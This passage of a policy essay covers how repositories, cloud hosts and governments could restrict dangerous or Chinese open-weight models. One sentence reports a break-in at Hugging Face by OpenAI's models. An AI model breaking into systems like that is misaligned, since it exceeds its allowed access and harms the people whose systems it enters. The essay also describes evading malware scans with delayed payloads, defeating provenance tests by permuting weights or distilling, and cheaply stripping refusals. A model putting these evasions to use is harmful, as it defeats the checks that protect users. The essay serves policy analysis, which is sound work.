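Copied documentation can make a malicious upload look genuine. The security site Hive Security describes a fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face whose page repeated the real one word for word. It became Hugging Face's top trending model and drew more than 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. A program hidden among the files stole data from Windows computers that ran it, though nobody knows how many did.

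Repositories could confirm that an account belongs to a company before letting it publish under the company's name. Checking every uploader's identity would make it harder for banned users to return and would give the police someone to question. Partnership on AI notes that enforcement through accounts works better against people who upload models than against people who download them. Determined uploaders could still borrow or buy an identity, and some honest developers who publish under pseudonyms would leave. A reasonable compromise would be to require proof of identity only once a model passes a certain number of downloads.

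Security scans check model files for malicious code. Files in some older formats can run code when opened, while a newer format, Safetensors, stores only the model's weights. Microsoft's Azure cloud requires Safetensors and a security scan before customers can import a model from Hugging Face, according to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026). Özcan and colleagues report that one commercial scanner, Guardian, has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open models.

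Other repositories do less. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found no malware scanning by the Chinese site ModelScope and none documented at OpenCSG or PyTorch Hub. No platform in the study fully isolated the custom code that some models run when they load. Attackers can also get past a scanner by uploading a harmless-looking program that downloads the malicious part later, as the fake OpenAI model did.

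These scans protect the person who downloads the model. They cannot show whether the model would help someone write malware, so a dangerous model can pass every scan.

### Matching prohibited weights

If a government prohibited a particular model, repositories could look for copies of it. An ordinary digital fingerprint finds only exact copies. To find altered ones, a repository can compare the models' weights. A fine-tuned model's weights stay close to its parent's, while two models trained separately end up with largely unrelated weights, even on the same data, because training starts from random numbers.

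One simple measure of this closeness is cosine similarity. If w and v are the weights of the same layer in two models, each written as one long list, then:

cos(w, v) = (w · v) / (|w| × |v|)

The result is 1 for identical lists. For two unrelated lists of 67 million random numbers, it is typically about 0.0001 from zero. If fine-tuning moves a list by 1% of its length in a random direction, the similarity to the original is still 0.99995. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison into a statistical test that calculates how likely two models' resemblance would be if their developers had trained them independently.

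An uploader can disguise a copy by reordering the model's internal units, which scrambles the lists without changing the model's answers. According to the paper, this can defeat the simpler version of its test, but another version is meant for such cases. An uploader can also publish only the small tables of changes that LoRA produces, which contain none of the original weights, and let users add them to the original themselves. Distillation avoids the test altogether, because a distilled model starts from its own random numbers.

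Similarity also does not show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model from the same family and compares how the weights are arranged around each of the two candidates. The method needs only the weights, and it still works after someone adds noise to them or deletes a small share. It could help settle a dispute between two uploaders who each accuse the other of copying.

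Other tests need only a model's answers, which would help a regulator examine an online service whose operator won't disclose which model it runs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, check whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, their test found 80% to 90% of the derivatives, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The largest model tested had 4 billion weights, about one seven-hundredth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test based on the order of the training examples, since later ones leave a stronger trace. This test requires the original developer's training records, which a hostile or defunct developer may not supply.

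Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, warn that mapping every model family on Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, while thousands of new models may arrive each day. Checking uploads against a short list of prohibited models is much easier. With 20 models on the list and 3,000 uploads a day, a repository would need 60,000 comparisons a day, each of which Casper and colleagues say takes little compute. They add that existing methods don't handle merged models, which have several parents, or models whose origin someone is actively hiding.

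Developers could help by building a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights. But Casper and colleagues cite tests in which compression, fine-tuning, merging or pruning (deleting less important weights) could make current watermarks undetectable. They also found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace copies in the technical documentation of 16 widely used models, although some developers may use such methods without reporting them.

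### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a repository hosts 2,000,000 models, including 2,000 prohibited ones. Its scanner finds 95% of the prohibited models and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,900 models correctly and 19,980 wrongly, so about 9% of its flags would be right. Automatically deleting every flagged model would remove more than ten lawful models for each prohibited one.

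Staff who spent 15 minutes on each flag would need about 5,470 hours, or roughly three people working for a year. A large company could afford that. Limiting the scan to certain models would reduce the work considerably:

| Models scanned | Prohibited models among them | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,900 | 19,980 | 9% | 5,470 hours |
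| The 20,000 most downloaded | 200 | 190 | 198 | 49% | 97 hours |
| The 2,000 most capable | 100 | 95 | 19 | 83% | 29 hours |

The lower two rows assume that prohibited models are ten and fifty times as common in those groups as on the whole site. If the 20,000 most downloaded models included only 20 prohibited ones, the scanner would flag 19 correctly and about 200 wrongly. The staff would still have far less work, but only 9% of the flags would be right, as before. The test by Nikolić and colleagues used a collection with many derivatives, so its high share of correct flags would likewise fall on a site where the derivatives of interest were rare.

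A second scanner could help more than a narrower scan. If it had the same error rates as the first but its errors were independent, running it only on the 21,880 flagged models would leave 1,805 correct flags and about 200 wrong ones, so about 90% of the remaining flags would be correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because both scanners might misclassify the same unusual models.

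Scanning only popular models is a sensible way to find those most likely to cause widespread harm, but in this example it would miss 1,800 of the 2,000 prohibited models. That is unacceptable for models made to produce child abuse images, because even a single user can do serious harm with one. For such models, Gorwa and Veale suggest searching names and descriptions for words that suggest a model's purpose, and hiring staff to look for problematic models.

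### Gates on downloads and holds on uploads

Repositories could require proof of age to download a pornographic image model, or proof of identity to download a model with dangerous skills. An outside company could do the checks, as Persona does for Anthropic. Gorwa and Veale doubt that login walls achieve much unless a site limits how many accounts each person can have or links accounts to real identities. They don't expect small developers to do such checks themselves.

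Checking users' identities before they download a model would deter some casual misuse and give investigators a list of people to contact after an attack, but any approved user could defeat the check by sharing the files. Every lawful user would also lose some privacy, including journalists and political dissidents who have good reason not to appear on the list. The check therefore makes sense only for the few models dangerous enough to justify that loss.

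A stronger rule would require repositories to withhold the most capable models until the developer showed test results. The repository could keep the files private and publish them once an approved tester confirmed that the tests had been done. A repository can read a model's size from the files but usually cannot see how much compute was used to train it, so the developer would have to declare the compute or supply a few benchmark scores. The repository could more easily check that a test report existed than judge whether the tests were any good.

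Partnership on AI sees several problems with reviewing models before upload. Developers often publish small improvements in quick succession, and some build their models in public from the start. A review could also make the repository look like a publisher responsible for its content instead of a neutral host. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by applying the hold only to new models above a high capability level and stating that a repository keeps its hosting exemption when it makes a required check. In the United States, a government-imposed hold would also need the protections against censorship that Vagle recommends.

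A developer could avoid the hold by publishing its model on its own website, on a foreign repository or through file sharing. But large companies that want business customers would probably comply, because those customers use the main repositories and cloud catalogues.

### Removal on official notice

The most demanding requirement would be to remove a model when an authority orders it. A useful order would identify the exact files, give the legal reason and set a deadline. The repository would take down the model, check later uploads against it, and tell the uploader how to appeal. This would catch known models and close copies, but not dangerous models that officials had not yet found.

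A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of causing "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The bill's sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Such an order could shut down a model on an inference host but not private copies of it.

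Orders can also be mistaken or political. A repository that faces a fine for keeping a model, but no penalty for wrongly removing one, has a strong incentive to delete the model before questioning the order. The law could counter this by requiring the repository to publish each order, without any dangerous details, and letting the uploader ask an independent body for a quick decision.

### What cloud companies can check

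Inference hosts and companies that rent out computers are both often called cloud providers, but they see different things:

| | Repository | Inference host | Company renting out computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | Yes | Only if it inspects customers' files |
| Requests and answers | No | Yes | Usually not |
| The customer | Account details, often unverified | Account and payment details | Account and payment details |
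| Power to stop later use | None over downloaded copies | Can refuse requests or close the account | Can close the account |

An inference host could check each model it loads against a list of prohibited ones, confirm who its business customers are, and look for signs of an attack in their requests. These checks could catch someone using an unrestricted model to attack one company after another, which a repository would never see. To protect confidential data, the host could scan requests automatically and keep only those it flags. Attackers could still use stolen accounts, split a task among several hosts, or buy access through a reseller, as the attacker in the South Korean breaches probably did. Resellers would therefore need to check their own customers.

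A company that only rents out computers can detect a large training run by counting the chips and hours a customer uses. But removing a model's refusals takes so little computing that it looks like any other small job.

People who disagree about export controls can agree that repositories and cloud hosts are important. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers publish weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* is much more sceptical of controls on chips and models, but it also recommends focusing policy on the places where people use AI, including cloud services, APIs and identity systems.

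No general US rule yet requires such customer checks. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report their transactions that could result in the training of large AI models with potential for malicious hacking. The proposal also covered foreign resellers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024). AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted. Its reporting duty would have covered large training runs, but not a criminal running a downloaded model.

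Two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants a compulsory system. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that he has called for cloud companies to screen clients that develop AI on their computers and report questionable behaviour. Microsoft can afford such checks more easily than its smaller competitors.

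One narrower rule is already in force. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it in mid-November as a way to stop customers from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres using controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, other countries under a US arms embargo, or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. Data centres therefore have to find out who owns their customers, but the licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent is based, not on whether the customer is misusing a model.

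### Small platforms and displaced models

Every extra duty is harder for a small repository to meet than for Hugging Face. Governments could pay for shared scanning tools and a common list of prohibited models, and could apply the more expensive duties only above a certain number of downloads. Small sites can have the advantage that curation and review are practical for a limited catalogue but not for millions of models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* describes OpenMMLab's collection as curated and reviewed. Removal orders should apply to sites of every size, or people would move prohibited models to the smallest ones.

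Some models do move elsewhere after a site removes them. When Civitai tightened its rules in 2023, one user reported spending an hour downloading models of celebrities before the site could remove them, and users later moved thousands of banned models to Hugging Face. People shared Meta's leaked LLaMA weights through BitTorrent, which lets users copy files directly from each other. Gorwa and Veale also describe Shoggoth, a model marketplace built on file-sharing technology specifically to prevent moderation.

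Complaints can even increase the supply of the models they target. When the artist SamDoesArts objected to a model that imitated their style, Civitai's staff replied that the complaint had led users to make many more, and promised a contest for the best imitation.

These cases show that removed models survive, but nobody measured how many people used them before and after removal. If a model had 100,000 downloads on a popular site before removal and 2,000 on an obscure one afterward, it would still be available, but far fewer people would be getting it. Regulators could learn much more by counting downloads on several sites before and after a removal.

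Displacement also exposes people to more malware when they move to less careful sites. It matters much more for some models than for others. An image model that runs on a home computer can easily keep circulating on file-sharing networks. For the largest language models, checks by companies that rent out servers would still be useful after repositories had removed the files.

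## Can a country restrict open models published abroad?

American repositories and cloud hosts carry many models from developers that the US government cannot supervise. Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model repository, according to a House investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). A law requiring every American developer to test its weights before publishing would not bind the Chinese developers Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The EU applies its AI Act to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but it may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets there.

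A country that wants to restrict a foreign model has to act on people and companies within its reach, such as businesses that host the model, pay its developer, sell chips to the developer or supply the country's own government.

### Export controls and published weights

The US Commerce Department can require a licence to export certain goods, software or technical information. This power does little to restrict Chinese models, because an American company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro is importing it.

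American export rules also generally exempt published software and technical information that anyone can obtain and pass on freely, such as files on a public website. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries (not including China) coordinate their export controls, has a similar exemption.

The Biden administration kept the exemption in January 2025, when it first put model weights under export control. Its rule covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and excluded any less capable than the best open model. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

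The US Commerce Department could narrow the export-control exemption for published software. It already controls some files that machines can use to make guns, even after someone has posted them online. A similar rule for dangerous weights might stop an American developer from publishing them, if the rule survived a free-speech challenge, or stop an American repository from sending a Chinese model abroad. It would not stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China or an American from downloading it.

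### The Entity List and sanctions

The Entity List names foreign organisations to which companies may not export controlled items without a licence. The US Commerce Department added Zhipu to the list in January 2025. Zhipu published GLM-5.3 nineteen months later, and Americans could download it. The American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have also integrated Zhipu's models, according to Just Security's August 2026 essay *Test, Standardize, Restrict*.

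Commerce considered listing several more Chinese laboratories in 2025. A source quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* expected this to cut off American access unless users had a licence. Zhipu's case suggests a listing would not stop downloads. It could still disrupt closer work between American hosts and the developer, since a host might need a licence to send the developer technical information. It could also put off companies that don't want to explain to customers why they use a listed supplier.

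Sanctions can go further and prohibit Americans from nearly all dealings with a named company. In the summer of 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies that distil American models without permission. A House bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, targets the same conduct, according to PixelMind AI's *Congress Pushes to Sanction Chinese Firms Stealing American AI Models*.

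The effect of sanctions would depend on the model's licence. A company that runs a model under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence owes the developer nothing and might never contact it. But Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, which sanctions could make illegal. Sanctions would most hurt Chinese developers that try to earn money from their open models, and might push them back towards free licences.

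Sanctions also face a legal obstacle. The emergency-powers law that authorizes most of them does not let the president block trade in "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they halted restrictions on TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. It is unsettled whether the exemption covers model weights.

### Bans on government use

A government has much more freedom to decide what it buys. Under a 2018 US law, a federal council reviews suppliers that may threaten national security and recommends whether to exclude them. The Department of Homeland Security can then order civilian agencies to exclude a supplier, and defence and intelligence officials can do the same for their own agencies (Inside Government Contracts, *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The first order, issued in 2025, excluded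 the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from intelligence agencies.

On 24 July 2026, DHS ordered civilian agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but it did not disclose the order until October (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*). Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have, including other companies' products built on DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order does not apply to national security systems. Agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, for example because removal would harm a critical mission. If that period began on 24 July, it ended four weeks before the Federal Register published the order.

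Most of the risks DHS lists concern DeepSeek's own service. Its servers are in China, it collects personal details when people create accounts, and security researchers found serious flaws in its iPhone app. None of this affects an agency that runs downloaded weights on its own computers. DHS also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which could affect a private copy.

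Some evidence supports that last concern. CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. If 20% of programs normally had such flaws, up to 30% would after such a prompt. This does not show that anyone planted the behaviour, but an agency has good reason to test for it before using the model to write software.

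The ban also applies to private contractors, which may not supply products covered by such an order or use them to perform a federal contract, and must keep checking for new orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A broader proposal by John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, is the No Adversarial AI Act, which would keep all AI models from "foreign adversary" countries out of federal systems (House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026)).

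### Rules for American hosts

The government could limit private use more directly by regulating the companies that run Chinese models for others. The Commerce Department has a separate power to prohibit technology from foreign adversaries that threatens American supply chains. Just Security argues that the department could use this power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs.

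Commerce has used the power in two ways that could serve as precedents. In June 2024 it banned the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, because Russian law could force it to help the country's intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned certain technology for internet-connected cars from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

The comparison with Kaspersky is weaker for open weights. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and gets regular updates from its maker. A model on an American server can run without any connection to its developer, so Commerce would need evidence of a danger in the weights themselves. The essay acknowledges that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary, and recommends that CAISI test Chinese models regularly before any ban. It estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a strong testing operation.

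The Commerce Department circulated draft supply-chain rules within the administration in the summer of 2025. The White House also considered an executive order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. According to Axios, officials who feared stifling innovation stopped both plans, along with the new Entity List additions and an official warning about Chinese laboratories. Support for restrictions grew again after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, partly because some of those officials had left.

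Host liability would shift responsibility for safety checks to hosts, who usually leave it to their customers. Microsoft, for example, tells customers in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight ones, and that customers must do the safety checks themselves. A liable host would have a reason to test a model and filter its output.

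No host can guarantee that a large model from any country is secure, so a rule requiring a guarantee would in effect be a ban. A better rule would make hosts liable if they skipped specified tests or ignored known flaws, regardless of where the model came from. If the rule covered only foreign models, a host could avoid liability by switching to an equally insecure American one.

The table compares what each tool could do to different users of a Chinese model in the United States:

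| Tool | Company running its own copy | Company hosting the model for others | Company paying the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | No effect on the copy | Little effect while published weights are exempt | Can limit technology sent to China |
| Entity List | No direct effect | Can limit technical exchanges with the developer | Payment stays legal, but exports need a licence |
| Sanctions | Uncertain, and hard to enforce | Could block a required licence agreement | Could prohibit payment |
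| Ban on government use | Affects federal contract work | Loses federal customers | Loses federal customers |
| Supply-chain rule | Possible, but hard to enforce | Could prohibit hosting | Could prohibit the transaction |
| Host liability | No effect | Higher costs, or withdrawal of the model | Depends on who runs the model |

A government may not need an outright ban to drive many companies away from Chinese models. One of Axios' sources described a "slower and more durable" approach that combines procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on companies that use the models.

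### What the House inquiry found

Some of that pressure has come from Congress. Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the Homeland Security Committee, opened a joint investigation in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb, the home-rental company, and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. They added the food-delivery company DoorDash in July. The committees collected documents and internal evaluations, questioned the companies, received classified briefings, and held private meetings with officials, researchers and industry. They published their findings, which have a classified annex, on 20 November.

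Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version helps handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. The lawmakers' committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk that users' data will be sent to China.

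DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that had each cost at least $5,000 to run, which is a low threshold. DoorDash said it might need six months to replace one model built into a larger system, but could switch away from most of the others almost immediately.

Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. Cursor has more than a million daily users, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*, and many of them may not have known they were using a model derived from a Chinese one.

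The chairmen compare this spread with that of cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. DoorDash's answers only partly support the comparison. A company can often replace a model by changing software, but as the chairmen point out, it first has to find every product that contains one. The chairmen are also concerned about the Chinese military's interest in the same models. A July tender for a military cyber-training facility required DeepSeek, and another project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network cut off from the internet.

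The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread adoption of Chinese open models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if nobody in Beijing acts. For a company that already has a model's weights, this leverage mostly concerns future versions.

These three examples cannot show how common such use is across the economy. The parts of the House report that Bot Mutiny reviewed did not allege that any of the three companies had broken the law. In a letter to DoorDash, the chairmen acknowledged that American firms may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower costs and ease of customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

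### What the committees recommend

The committees make 12 recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies.

One proposal would ban models developed in China from the federal government's own systems and from contractors' work for it, with few exceptions. The ban would also cover high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Congress would need to define those functions carefully. Controlling a power station is clearly high-risk, but answering a utility's billing questions probably is not.

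An "AI bill of materials" would list the models in a product, and a common standard would help buyers trace where those models came from. Agencies need something like this to enforce the DeepSeek order, since they cannot remove a product built on DeepSeek without knowing what it contains. Honest suppliers could easily provide such a list. To check dishonest suppliers, the government could use the provenance tests that compare two models' weights or answers.

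Just Security objects that buyers learn little from a label naming a Chinese model unless they can also see public test results. The committees' call for systematic evaluation of Chinese models partly answers this objection. Buyers would learn more if the same tests also covered American models, because they need to know whether an American replacement is any better.

The committees also call for a national effort to build American open-weight models. In the most recent independent ranking they reviewed, the best American model was tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon published Ergo eleven days after the House report, so that gap may have narrowed. A competitive American model at a similar price would draw users away from Chinese ones without a ban, and the Manhattan Institute's plan for scheduled releases could reassure users that the model would have successors. But dangerous Chinese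 models would still be available, and the American model would need the same safety tests.

### Slowing the next model

The US government has also tried to protect the American models that Chinese developers learn from. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of large-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, the agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

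According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the companies allegedly spread their requests across many services and used proxies known as "transfer stations" to hide the requests' origin. The agencies advise American developers to detect unusual patterns of use, share information about them, and subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation. Altering answers could harm a legitimate customer whose heavy use looks suspicious.

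The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. The amount of text alone does not establish this, since ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. But well-chosen answers from a stronger model can teach much more per token than ordinary web text, especially late in training, so blocking distillation might slow these developers considerably, though they could still train models by other means.

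Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says Moonshot used advanced chips both directly and through clusters in Thailand, and distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Restrictions on chips and rented computing could delay or weaken Moonshot's next model, but they would not affect the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

### How restrictions could fail or backfire

Those existing copies are the main reason to doubt that any ban would work. Removing the files from American hosts would mainly reduce casual use, as with a ban on a domestic model. The models would remain on foreign servers, where an attacker could rent access.

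Derivative models make a ban harder to define as well as to enforce. Suppose an American company fine-tunes the Chinese model Qwen, merges it with an American model and sells the result under its own name. Lawmakers would have to decide how much American work makes it an American model. The EU's one-third compute test would class nearly all such models as Chinese, while a lower threshold would let companies escape the ban with modest retraining. Neither test would determine whether the derivative still had the original's flaws.

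The cost would vary widely between companies. If Airbnb replaced Qwen with a model that cost one cent more per exchange with guests and hosts, it would pay about $290,000 more a year. At ten cents more, it would pay about $2.9 million. A company of Airbnb's size could afford either, but a start-up whose whole product depends on a cheap Chinese model might not be able to afford a higher price per exchange, and it would also have to pay for the switch.

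Chinese industry experts quoted in the Global Times article *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) also warn that restrictions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper is Chinese state media, but many American companies share the concern. David Sacks says the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Whether or not security concerns justify the restrictions, they would help those laboratories commercially.

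American restrictions on Chinese open models might also do little to slow China's industry. *Two Loops*, a paper from the USCC, which advises Congress on China, describes how cheap open models spread through Chinese factories and logistics networks and produce data for improving later models. An American ban would not interrupt that process, and Alibaba does not automatically receive such data when Airbnb runs a private copy of Qwen.

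Allied governments may be reluctant to follow an American ban. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed them that Washington could cut off their citizens' access to a closed American model overnight. Allies that want to avoid this dependence have a strong reason to value weights they can keep, including Chinese ones. American open-weight models would offer the same security, and joint tests could help persuade allies to avoid a particular Chinese model. Allies would probably be less receptive to pressure to replace Qwen with a closed American service.

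### Could Beijing limit releases itself?

The Chinese government could restrict future Chinese models more effectively than Washington could, because it can stop a Chinese developer before it uploads the weights. It has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, but has not stopped the leading releases so far.

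China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export without permission. It added recommendation algorithms in 2020, during the dispute over TikTok's sale, and could add the weights of advanced models. Officials could also simply tell developers not to publish.

Webster gives several reasons why Beijing might prefer to keep releases open. Open releases put Chinese technology into foreign products, attract customers to Chinese cloud services, and challenge American companies' expensive closed models. They also suit developers with too few chips to serve every user themselves, because customers can run the models on their own hardware.

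Developers could also close their models for commercial reasons, and the stricter licences on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 may be a step in that direction. If the next versions were available only through Chinese APIs, fewer people would get dangerous weights. American companies could not run the new versions privately, and those that switched to the APIs would send their data to the developers' servers.

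### Prospects for an international agreement

No international agreement limits the publication of model weights. The closest existing arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which the United States, Britain and eight other governments share testing methods. Just Security proposes that close partners assess new models together and invite governments outside the network, such as India, Israel and Taiwan, to take part. Joint findings would make restrictions harder for Beijing to dismiss as protectionism.

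China is not in the network, and an agreement among American allies alone would leave Chinese developers free to publish. In his July speech, Xi called for better measures against loss of control over AI, which offers some basis for wider talks. But he also promoted open source in that speech, and the US government is threatening Chinese developers with sanctions.

A narrow agreement on biological weapons, which Amodei thinks is possible, would be more realistic than a general limit on open models. The United States and China could each promise to test how much their own developers' models help with making such weapons, and to hold back any that exceeded an agreed level. Either side could check the other's published models by downloading them. But by then anyone else could have a copy too, so the two governments would also need to share test results before each release.
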